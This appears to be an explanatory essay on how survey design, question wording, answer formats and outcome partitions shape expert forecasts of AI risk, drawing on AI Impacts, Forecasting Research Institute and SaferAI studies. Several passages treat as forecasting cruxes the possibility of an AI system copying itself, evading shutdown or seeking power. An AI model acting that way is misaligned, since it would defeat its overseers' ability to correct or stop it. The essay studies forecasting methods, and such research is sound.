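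The 3.4% depends on how the team divided answers into categories. Worries about keeping AI in line with human values and under human control fall into a separate category, "alignment and control", which accounts for 4.0% of answers. Advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) also have their own categories. Karanam says that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. Together, the five categories cover between 4% of answers, if they overlap as much as possible, and 12%, if they don't overlap at all. The higher figure would be more than for any single worry on the list. The team did merge categories elsewhere, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

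Even at 12%, existential risk and related concerns would be the main worry of only about one researcher in eight. So the UCL survey is good evidence that few researchers rank extinction first. But its advice to policymakers depends on researchers also thinking extinction improbable, or something close to it, and the survey provides no evidence of that because it included no question about probability. A 5% chance of extinction might deserve a good deal of government attention even if every researcher in the country worried more about fake news.

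The same two surveys differ on the speed of AI development. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten respondents disagreed while 29% agreed. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% chose faster than the current speed while 35% chose slower. The first result suggests that researchers lean towards caution and the second that they are almost evenly split, but the two are compatible because a researcher who wants progress to be "somewhat faster" can still reject "as quickly as possible".

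O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 51% think artificial general intelligence is inevitable, but as Tech Brew pointed out, the question had no timeline. Someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 would give the same answer. How much this matters depends on the organizer's purpose. The UCL team didn't need dates to learn whether belief in inevitability goes with other attitudes, but a government planning for the next decade would have needed them.

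The organizer also chooses which questions to emphasize when reporting the results. The first report on the survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), listed 13 findings in its summary, none of them about existential risk. A year later, the 3% figure appeared in the abstract of O'Donovan and colleagues' paper.

### Splitting a question into parts

Organizers who want a figure for a complicated risk often ask experts about its parts and then calculate the total, a method called decomposition. This helps because an expert on phishing may have no opinion about the total damage from AI-assisted crime but a good idea of how often a phishing email works. It also means that the organizer decides how to divide the risk into parts.

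*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) shows how many such decisions there are. After several rounds of discussion with four security experts, the SaferAI team settled on nine cyberattack scenarios, including ransomware and disruption to infrastructure, and built a model of each. Each model uses the four factors described earlier, from the number of attackers to the damage per attack, and takes its attack steps from a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics.

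The team then had to connect these factors to the abilities of AI systems. It chose two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which are sets of hacking tasks for testing AI systems. The team asked estimators what value a factor would take if an AI system could solve tasks of a certain difficulty. Nine security experts answered for one of the nine models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The team also used language models in the role of experts for all nine.

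Each of these choices limits what the total can reflect. A scenario outside the nine adds nothing to the estimated risk. If attackers benefit from a skill that neither benchmark tests, such as deceiving an employee over the phone, the estimators have to guess how good AI systems are at it from the hacking scores. And once AI systems can solve every task in both benchmarks, the estimated risk stops rising, even if the systems keep improving.

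The choice of scenarios can determine whether a study finds that AI raises risk. In seven of the nine models, AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above a baseline with little or no use of AI. An organizer who had the resources for only two models and picked the other two would have found no increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but they argue that publishing them is worthwhile because it lets critics say which specific estimate they reject.

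The nine experts varied much more in their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, than of probabilities. Unlike a probability, which can't exceed 1, a count has no fixed upper limit. So an organizer who builds a model mainly from counts can expect wider disagreement about the total than one who builds it from probabilities.

Errors also multiply. If experts overstate each of six factors by 10%, the product is about 77% too high (1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77). The errors would partly cancel if they were independent rather than biased in the same direction.

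Facilitators also choose whether to combine the experts' estimates before or after multiplying the parts together. In the earlier example, two experts both believed 9%, but averaging each part first gave 25%. Medians have the same problem as means. Here three experts estimate the chance that criminals will attempt a certain attack and the chance that it succeeds if they do.

| | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Product |
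|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Second expert | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Third expert | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Median of the column | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

If an organizer multiplies each expert's two probabilities and then takes the median of the products, the result is 0.09. Taking the median of each probability first and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from the same answers, nearly three times as much. The results differ because the experts who think an attempt is likely think success is unlikely, and taking the medians separately discards that relationship.

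Murray and colleagues avoid this by running each expert's estimates through the whole model before combining the results. The final distribution is then a mixture of the experts' individual results. In the small example, an equal mixture has a mean of about 0.14. This method is easy to defend because every total it produces comes from some expert's beliefs, but it doesn't account for factors or scenarios that the organizer left out.

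### Choosing questions by a rule

Some organizers have tried to choose questions by a rule rather than by their own sense of what is interesting. The usual rule is to prefer questions whose answers would most change people's minds about some larger question. An event that would change minds in this way is often called a crux.

The size of the change can be scored. Let *p* be an expert's current probability of a catastrophe and *q* her probability that the crux event happens. If it happens she will revise *p* to *a*, and if it doesn't she will revise it to *b*. One simple measure of the crux's value of information is

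*q*(*a* − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)².

This is how much she can expect her Brier score on the catastrophe to improve once she knows whether the crux event happened. The maximum is *p*(1 − *p*), which is the improvement she could expect from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur.

For example, an expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. She sees a 20% chance that by 2030 testers will find an AI system able to copy itself and evade shutdown. If they do, she will raise her estimate to 30%, and if they don't, she will lower it to 5%. The value of the question is 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.01. A question that would settle whether the catastrophe happens has the maximum value, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so this one scores about 11% of the maximum. A question can score badly because its answer may leave her estimate where it was, or because the answer that would move her may be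 very unlikely.

Cruxes are rarely independent. If an AI system can evade shutdown, it is more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI systems, so an expert can't simply add up how much each discovery would change their forecast on its own. To account for this, the organizer can use a conditional tree, asking how likely the first event is, then how likely the second is if the first happens and if it doesn't, and so on. The Forecasting Research Institute has used experts' forecasts to build such a tree for AI risk, aiming to make it as informative as possible.

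A tree of five successive yes-or-no questions requires 63 forecasts, 31 for the questions themselves and 32 for the chance of catastrophe at the end of each path. Experts are unlikely to answer all 63 carefully, so someone has to prune the tree, which means choosing questions again. A smaller exercise can ask about only a few conditions. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, partly to find out where experts disagree most. In it, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the acceleration of AI progress and its effects on society under several hypothetical conditions.

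In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the most ambitious attempt to find the questions that divide people, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and proposed cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

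The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The remaining gap doesn't seem to come from ignorance of the other side's case, since both groups could summarize each other's arguments well.

The cruxes did not explain much of the disagreement either. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute estimated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or about 5%. The best questions did a little better when judged by how much they would teach each person separately. For at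 least half of each group, there was a question whose answer would teach them at least 5–10% as much as being told whether the catastrophe would happen.

The small effect on the gap has a mathematical explanation. If a person is consistent, her probability today equals the average of the probabilities she would hold after learning each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. As a result, when two people agree on how likely each answer is, learning the answer can't narrow the gap between them on average. The skeptics and the concerned gave almost the same chance, 90% and 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, so asking that question would do almost nothing to bring the groups together.

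Forecasting questions often cover the near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many AI capabilities, which are easy to score, but in this project these subjects did not seem to be strong cruxes. The concerned participants' highest-ranked cruxes were mostly about research on aligning AI with human aims, while the skeptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. An organizer who used only one group's list would leave out most of what could change the other group's mind.

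A rule of this kind can rank questions only by what they reveal about a target question, and the organizers chose the target. They asked about existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned group's median was more than 150 times the skeptics'. When they asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including extinction, major falls in population and very low well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI will go badly wrong was therefore about when it would happen and how severe the harm had to be to count. If the organizers had chosen the longer and broader question as the target from the start, the participants would have been trying to explain a much smaller gap, and would probably have looked for different cruxes.

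## How a question is worded and how the answer must be given

After choosing a topic, organizers must write the question and decide whether experts should answer with, for example, a percentage, a year or odds. The best evidence on how much these choices affect AI forecasts comes from split-sample tests in the AI Impacts surveys. Grace and colleagues collected forecasts in October 2023, before much of the progress that the surveyed researchers were trying to predict.

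### Every task and every occupation

Some respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, which the survey defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counts as fully automatable when machines could do the whole job without human help, at a lower cost and to a higher standard than people. Both groups were told to ignore advantages that come only from being human, as with jury members, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

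For tasks, the pooled forecast reached 50% in 2047. For occupations, it reached 50% in 2116.

These dates are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do the tasks that make up any job, so full automation of labor should be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. The pooled forecast put it 69 years later. Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, cites this gap as a reason to distrust forecasts that rest on a single wording. One LEAP author replied that people can reasonably dispute whether "all tasks" and "all occupations" mean the same thing. There is room for dispute because a job also requires someone to coordinate its tasks. But coordination is itself a task, so the reply may explain how respondents read the questions without making their answers consistent.

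Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Before the occupations question, respondents predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and predict when that would happen.

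The missing assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap. The occupations forecast was 10% by 2037. The tasks forecast was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so it may have been around 30% by 2037. If disruption alone explained the difference between 30% and 10%, respondents would have had to believe there was a two-thirds chance of some disaster holding up AI progress within 14 years.

The preceding questions are a more plausible cause. Thinking of the job that is hardest to automate reminds respondents that full automation can't come before that job is automated. Respondents asked about "every task" get no such reminder and may picture typical tasks. An organizer could check this by dividing respondents into four groups, each answering either the tasks or the occupations question, with or without the list of jobs beforehand.

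Expressing the difference in years also makes it look larger. The occupations forecast rises from 10% to 50% over 79 years, an average of about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, a five-point change in the probability moves the 50% date by about a decade.

The choice of question can even change the trend, which an organizer might hope to measure reliably by repeating the same wording.

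| Survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the tasks date barely moved, while the occupations date moved later by 28 years. An organizer who asked only the tasks question would have reported that opinion was steady, and one who asked only the occupations question would have reported growing skepticism. The 2022 survey was fairly small, so sampling error may account for some of this. Between 2022 and 2023, the tasks date moved earlier by 13 years and the occupations date by 48. An organizer using either question would therefore have found that researchers' forecasts shortened in that period, though by different amounts.

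### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents received fixed years and were asked how likely machines were to be better than humans at every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half received fixed probabilities and were asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A person with a settled view should give the same forecast in either format. But the 50% date was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. Fixed years had also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

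The published date of 2047 combines the answers from the two formats. Counting from 2023, the half of respondents given fixed probabilities reached 50% in 2040, and the half given fixed years reached it in 2057. Either format alone would have been defensible, so the organizers could have moved the date by at least ten years without changing the definition of machine intelligence.

Misunderstanding may explain part of the difference. With fixed years, the probabilities are cumulative, so the chance for 20 years can't be lower than the chance for 10. Grace and colleagues excluded answers from 206 people, roughly 15% of those given this format, because their probabilities fell over time. Some people seem to have treated the three numbers as shares of 100%. Suppose a respondent sees a 20% chance in the first decade, 30% in the second and 50% in the two decades after that. She should enter 20%,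 50% and 100%. If she enters 20%, 30% and 50% instead, her 50% date moves from 20 years away to 40. Her numbers still rise, so the error is hard to detect, and nobody knows how many respondents made it.

The form of the answer also affects how much a few extreme responses shift the mean. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to guess what each group believed about AI systems having subjective experience. Some gave a percentage for a fixed date, and others gave a year for a fixed probability. When members of the public guessed the public's view as a percentage, the mean was 44% and the median 40%. When they gave years, which have no upper limit, the mean was 2118 and the median 2050.

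The comparison between groups was less sensitive to format. Whether they answered in percentages or years, each group, researchers and the public, on average thought the other was more inclined to expect such systems. The choice of format may therefore matter less to an organizer who wants to know which of two groups expects something sooner than to one who wants a date.

### Wordings that made little difference

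Other variations tested in the 2023 survey had much smaller effects. Respondents received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts gives the exact wordings, which differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a time limit.

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
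|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median answer was 10% for the loss-of-control question and 5% for the broad question about AI advances, but the underlying answers were closer than these medians suggest. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents giving at least 10% passes one half. That share was only four percentage points higher for the loss-of-control question, a difference that could be due to chance.

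The answers were not entirely logical, though. Respondents gave somewhat lower numbers for extinction within 100 years than for the total risk, as they should, since it is only part of that risk. Loss of control is also only part of the risk from AI advances, but it did not get lower numbers. AI Impacts argues that if even the narrower questions have medians of at least 5%, the typical researcher must put the whole risk at 5% or more. This holds only if people give a part of the risk a lower number than the whole, which they did not reliably do. Answers to the broad question support the 5% figure better because they don't depend on that inference.

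These three questions all ask for a percentage and combine extinction with severe disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and some respondents' comments mentioned other outcomes. A question about extinction alone might have produced a lower median.

Another small change in wording had no effect on the answers. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research and gave examples of what it includes. Half of the respondents saw four examples, and the other half also saw a fifth about bias in AI systems. Overall, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

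Results were stable when a phrase changed but the form of the answer stayed the same. They were unstable when that form changed, or when the definition changed together with the questions before it. The subject probably matters too. AI researchers may well have had an opinion on safety research before the survey, and a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more" hides small shifts in that opinion. Fewer will have worked out a date for the automation of every job, and a date has no upper limit. This explanation was made after the fact and covers only a handful of tests. It also doesn't settle whether the extinction medians were stable because researchers hold firm views or because every version required a percentage.

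Without a split-sample test, even a large difference between surveys is weak evidence of a wording effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put the extinction question to the audience at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adding the assumption that AI development continues unimpeded. After the event, the median answer among 89 participants was 70%. The AI Impacts survey had different respondents, no talk and no such assumption, so comparing the two results can't show how much the assumption contributed to the difference.

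### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of answer format on extinction forecasts comes from a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran on the public alongside its 2022 tournament. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the test to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute used Prolific, an online platform for survey participants, to recruit several hundred people, whom Grace and colleagues describe as college graduates.

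When asked for percentages, these people gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The researchers then showed the same people a list of eight or ten events with known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

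Since 5% is 1 in 20, the estimate for all causes fell by a factor of 750,000. In a world of eight billion people, that lowers the expected number of deaths from 400 million to about 530. The public's first answers cannot easily be dismissed as uninformed, because they were close to those of the tournament's participants. For extinction from any cause, the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%.

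The test has two weaknesses. The same people answered twice, so they may have taken the second request as a hint that their first answers were too high. The researchers also introduced the odds format and the examples together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) disagreed about the second point. One thought the odds format would be enough, because people meet odds in lotteries and percentages in election forecasts. Another suspected that the long list of very unlikely events was responsible, and suggested testing this by giving some people tiny probabilities written as percentages and others everyday odds, such as 1 in 2 for a coin toss. The institute's follow-up partly supports the second reader. When the researchers removed the least likely examples, several respondents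 chose the lowest probability still on the list. The examples evidently matter, although the format may too.

It is unknown whether experts would react the same way. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the tournament's experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still transform the estimates. In September 2024, Karger said the institute had not yet tried the test on experts or superforecasters.

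AI Impacts doubts that its own results have this problem. A researcher who thinks the risk is 0.0001% but feels she should enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how she would arrive at 5%. But the public sample gave a median of 5%, and then gave 1 in 15 million. A better argument is that researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI give probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who haven't. If comparison with other rare events lowered people's estimates, one might expect the first group to give lower probabilities. Still, some people think about AI risk because they are already worried, and they may never have compared it with lightning. AI Impacts is right that an estimate isn't more reliable just because it is lower.

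Words and percentages can also give different impressions of what people believe. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* describes two surveys of Americans. The earlier one offered verbal categories, and an estimated 66% thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". The later one asked for a percentage, and the median probability by 2100 was 15%. The surveys used different samples and time horizons, so this is only a hint that people who choose "not at all likely" might give a substantial probability if asked for a number.

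### Is this only a problem with tiny probabilities?

Yarrow also cited the odds result as proof that a question's wording can badly bias the answers. The LEAP author replied that this confuses framing, which is mainly about how a question is phrased, with the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities. If that is right, the result is a reason for caution about extinction estimates but gives little reason to doubt forecasts nearer the middle of the scale.

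The LEAP author is right about the size of the effect. Changing a 50% estimate by a factor of 750,000 would turn an even chance into a near impossibility, and no reasonable format is likely to do that. Someone who thinks an event is almost impossible has very little room between 0% and 1% on a percentage scale to say how unlikely it is, while odds let her be as specific as she needs.

The problem is not confined to low probabilities, because forecasts in the middle of the scale also depend considerably on the form of the answer. The difference between 17 and 34 years in the 2023 survey concerned the date at which the chance of machines outperforming people at every task reaches 50%.

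The organizer still chooses the answer format and the examples, so calling framing a measurement problem doesn't reduce her power. The LEAP paper acknowledges that framing is always present to some degree and says that LEAP includes tests of it.

Such tests are necessary because the answers to one version of a question don't show how its wording affected them. In the same exchange, a defender of LEAP suggested that the responses to one of its questions gave little sign that the wording had misled people. Yarrow replied that nobody can tell without asking the question in another way. The AI Impacts results support Yarrow, since the answers about tasks gave no reason to expect 2116 for occupations.

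### Distorted beliefs or new answers

The two main interpretations of these effects are that experts already hold beliefs, which some wordings distort, and that, as suggested earlier, they form an answer only when asked.

How a question affects the answer may depend on the subject. Zimmer (2013), in *The Estimation of Subjective Probabilities via Categorical Judgments of Uncertainty*, examined how asking for numbers or words interferes with people's knowledge of how often things happen. Zimmer suggests that people may keep track of the frequency of repeated events automatically. If so, a doctor asked how often a common treatment fails already remembers something about the frequency, which the question could distort. Forecasting a rare event requires weighing arguments for and against it, which a person may not have done before.

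For most of the researchers in the 2023 survey, the second interpretation seems more likely. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and 10.3% about its social impacts. Those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the impacts gave the same median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. Many of them are unlikely to have worked out a probability before the survey. But their answers weren't necessarily arbitrary. Respondents in 2023 gave earlier dates than those in 2022 for both the tasks and the occupations questions, which suggests that they were drawing on the AI progress they had seen in between.

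The two interpretations give an organizer different reasons to prefer one version of a question. If experts have beliefs that wording distorts, the right version is the one that distorts them least. The organizer could ask each expert both versions, point out any conflict, and see which answer the expert stands by. Blending the formats, as Grace and colleagues did, would also be sensible if one makes dates too early and the other too late, but the blend will still be off if both err in the same direction.

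If experts construct their answers when asked, no version of the question reports what they thought beforehand, and 2047 does not approximate a date that researchers already had in mind. The organizer can still test which version leads people to forecast well. Karger suggests using rare events whose probabilities are known, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. In 2024 he described an experiment like this, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov. With forecasts from only a few hundred people, some formats were already producing more accurate answers than others. Such a test is useful whether or not experts construct their answers, but a format that helps people estimate deaths from lightning may not help them weigh arguments about extinction.

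When there is no outcome to check, forecasts can also be tested for logical consistency. The dates for tasks and occupations can't both be right under the definitions respondents received, so an organizer who asks both questions knows that at least one answer is wrong, but needs further evidence to tell which. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own research area had come towards human-level performance since they entered it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years forecast for tasks than to the 93 years for occupations. This supports the tasks date, but only weakly, because a single research area is much narrower than all human work.

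## Which outcomes are offered to choose from

An organizer can list several outcomes, called outcome options or bins, and have experts pick one or divide 100% among them instead of giving a single number. The experts' answers can depend on where the organizer draws the lines between options, which wouldn't happen if they simply reported fixed beliefs. Suppose one panel gives a 10% chance to "a catastrophe caused by AI". A second panel with the same beliefs is asked separately about a catastrophe caused by people misusing AI and one caused by AI in any other way. The second panel's two answers should add up to 10%, but in experiments of this kind they usually add up to more.

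### Why splitting an outcome makes it seem likelier

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence in its favor, called its support. If *s*(A) is the support for one hypothesis and *s*(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

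*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Ordinary probability theory requires two descriptions of the same event to have the same probability, but support theory does not. "Unpacking" a description, or replacing it with a list of its parts, usually raises its support because people think of possibilities they had overlooked or take the ones they had in mind more seriously.

For example, an expert's support for "AI catastrophe" might be 1 and her support for "no AI catastrophe" 9, so she gives a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the organizer instead asks about a catastrophe "through an engineered pandemic, loss of control over AI or some other route", the support might rise to 2 and her answer to 2/11, or 18%. Listing many ways for things to go well has the opposite effect. If it raises the support for "no AI catastrophe" from 9 to 19, her answer falls from 10% to 5%.

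Tversky and Koehler confirmed both effects in experiments. They also found that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them add up to 100%, so an organizer can't detect these effects by checking that the answers for "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" are consistent. The sum of people's estimates for the parts of an outcome exceeded their estimate for the whole by more when they judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, such as how many patients in a thousand will recover. Asking for frequencies is little help with human extinction, because there is no set of similar cases to count.

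Support theory explains the effect by what the options bring to mind, but how the options are divided matters even when they bring nothing new to mind. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every option an equal probability, then adjust towards what they believe, but not far enough. They call this starting point an "ignorance prior", because someone who knew nothing about the options would have no reason to favor any of them. The result is partition dependence, which means that the probability people give an outcome changes with the number of options offered and how those options divide the possible outcomes.

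Fox and Clemen found partition dependence both with separate events and with quantities divided into ranges. Ranges are a useful test because few people need reminding that a temperature between 20 and 24 degrees is possible. They also considered three explanations that others had proposed for a similar bias in fault trees, diagrams of the ways a machine can fail. People may find listed events easier to think of, interpret the categories differently, or treat the list as a hint about the answer the organizer wants. None could fully explain the results.

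### How strong is the pull toward equal shares?

A simple formula captures the idea. Let *p* be a person's belief about one option, *n* the number of options and *w* the strength of the pull toward equal shares, from 0 to 1. Then

judged probability = *w*/*n* + (1 − *w*)*p*.

If *w* is 0, she reports her belief, and if *w* is 1, she gives every option the same probability. Here are the answers of someone with *w* = 0.2 who believes an outcome has a 1% chance.

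| Options offered | From equal shares | From her belief | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.8% | 10.8% |
| 5 | 4% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

Her answer changes nearly fourfold although her belief stays the same. The value of 0.2 is an illustration, not a measurement of AI experts. The distortion is largest, relative to the belief, when someone thinks an outcome is very unlikely. If she thought one of five options had a 20% chance, her answer would match her belief, because an equal share is also 20%.

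How the options are divided matters as well as how many there are. If the organizer splits the worst of five outcomes in two, the person in the example gives the two parts a combined 7.5%, instead of the 4.8% they gave the undivided outcome. The same issue arises with Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel, which divided probability among severity levels.

The formula simplifies models that researchers have used. In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008), Clemen and Ulu also combine two terms, one for equal shares and one for the underlying support for the event. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (2016), Prava, Clemen and colleagues developed a model for online questionnaires and workbooks. Their model takes a weighted average of the expert's own probability, the effect of the partition,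 and two "anchors" based on her earlier answers. The simple formula leaves out this carryover from earlier answers, in which an expert who has just written 30% may stay too close to 30% on the next question.

Experiments give some idea of how large *w* can be. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich showed that an organizer can change the partition without displaying any list. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't. Asking how likely it is that next week's hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of these experiments with 603 Americans recruited online. They randomly assigned each person questions that suggested either two possibilities or a different division.

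Dividing the difference between the two groups' mean answers by the difference between the equal shares gives an estimate of *w* for each question.

| Event | Equal share under the two wordings | Mean answer under the two wordings | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% and 14% | 31.9% and 26.7% | 0.15 |
| A sports result, one of seven | 50% and 14% | 27.7% and 25.1% | 0.08 |
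| One company's shares rise most, out of 30 | 50% and 3% | 19.8% and 18.0% | 0.04 |
| A weather event covering five cases out of seven | 50% and 71% | 56.8% and 66.9% | 0.47 |
| A job candidate receives an offer, one of ten | 50% and 10% | 59.9% and 47.5% | 0.31 |

The two weather questions and the job question showed clear effects. The sports question showed a significant effect on one statistical test but not on another, and the shares question showed no clear effect. Ding and Feldman call this a mostly successful replication, with weaker effects than in 2003. In a further experiment, people chose between $10 for certain and $50 if a particular company's shares rose most that day. In the original study, 23% took the gamble under the wording that suggested two possibilities and 11% under the other wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, which did not support an effect.

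The pull toward equal shares is evidently real, but its strength varies widely from question to question. An organizer therefore can't use a value of *w* from one study to correct the answers in another.

Fox and Clemen found that the choice of outcomes offered had a smaller effect on people who knew more about the subject, and See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006) also studied how the effect varies with expertise and confidence. But leading experts in decision analysis, the field that advises organizations on choices under uncertainty, were still susceptible, so skill with probabilities is evidently not enough protection. AI researchers are probably well protected when they forecast test scores in their own area, but much less so when they divide probability among possible futures for humanity, a subject most of them have thought little about.

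Asking for a range instead of a single probability doesn't solve the problem either. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people without special training gave lower and upper probabilities, and these bounds also depended on how the possible outcomes were divided. So the bounds that structured protocols often collect may be distorted in the same way as the best estimate.

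### Prediction markets show the same effect

People might judge more carefully when money is at stake. In a prediction market, participants trade claims that pay out if an event happens, and the price indicates how likely traders think the event is. For example, a price of $6.50 for a claim that pays $10 implies a 65% chance. Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can try to profit by trading against it.

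In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013), Sonnemann, Camerer, Fox and Langer tested whether trading in a market removes partition dependence. In a laboratory experiment, 192 people traded claims on financial, sports and weather events. The researchers divided the possible values of each quantity into four intervals. They then merged the two highest intervals for one group of traders and the two lowest for another, so each group saw three options.

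A summary in The Journalist's Resource gives the example of the temperature in Münster. One group could trade separate claims on a temperature of 20 to 23.9°C and on a higher one. The average closing prices implied chances of 35.4% and 49.6%, or 85% together. The other group could trade a single claim on any temperature above 20°C, and its price implied a 70.7% chance. Across all events of each type, splitting an interval raised the total implied probability by 26.7 percentage points for finance, 22.9 for sports and 14.9 for weather.

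These effects are large. With equal shares, the split interval would get two-thirds of the probability and the merged one a third, so the gap under the formula is *w*/3. That makes *w* about 0.80 for finance, 0.69 for sports and 0.45 for weather. The finance and sports values are well above any in Ding and Feldman's replication. The traders had little time and may have known little about the quantities, so these values may not apply to experts, but nothing in them suggests that money weakens the pull toward equal shares.

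The two groups traded separately, which probably helped the difference persist. In a shared market, a trader could have bought the single claim for 70.7 cents and sold the two separate ones for 85 cents together, for a certain profit. Enough trades like this would have brought the prices together. Experts answering a survey are like the separate groups, since they normally see only one list.

The effect also appeared in a longer second experiment, in which 456 people traded for several weeks on the 2006 basketball playoffs and soccer World Cup. According to Caltech, where Camerer works, one group could bet on the Miami Heat winning four to seven games or eight to eleven, while the other had a single range of four to eleven. The participants' own probabilities for the split ranges added up to more than those for the merged ranges, by a median of 20 percentage points in basketball and 15 in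 soccer.

The researchers then looked at 153 real markets, run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, in which traders bet on economic statistics. The prices predicted the statistics adequately but leaned toward equal probabilities for all the intervals. In data on 6.3 million racehorse starts, bettors gave long shots a higher chance in races with fewer runners, where splitting the probability equally gives each horse a larger share. Traders and horses were not randomly assigned in these markets, so this evidence is weaker than the experiments. Sonnemann and colleagues say that it is consistent with partition dependence and that no rival theory can explain all four sets of results.

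### Five outcomes for humanity

In the best-known question of this kind about AI, described earlier, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence. The best was "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Between them came a mostly good outcome, a roughly neutral one and a mostly bad one.

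Of the respondents, 38% gave the last option at least a 10% chance, compared with 41–51% for the three direct questions about extinction or severe disempowerment. A direct question suggests two possibilities, that the disaster happens or doesn't, so an even split gives disaster 50%, rather than the 20% it gets among five options. We would therefore expect a lower figure for the five-option question under partition dependence. We would also expect it under support theory, because a list of good and neutral outcomes unpacks the alternative to disaster.

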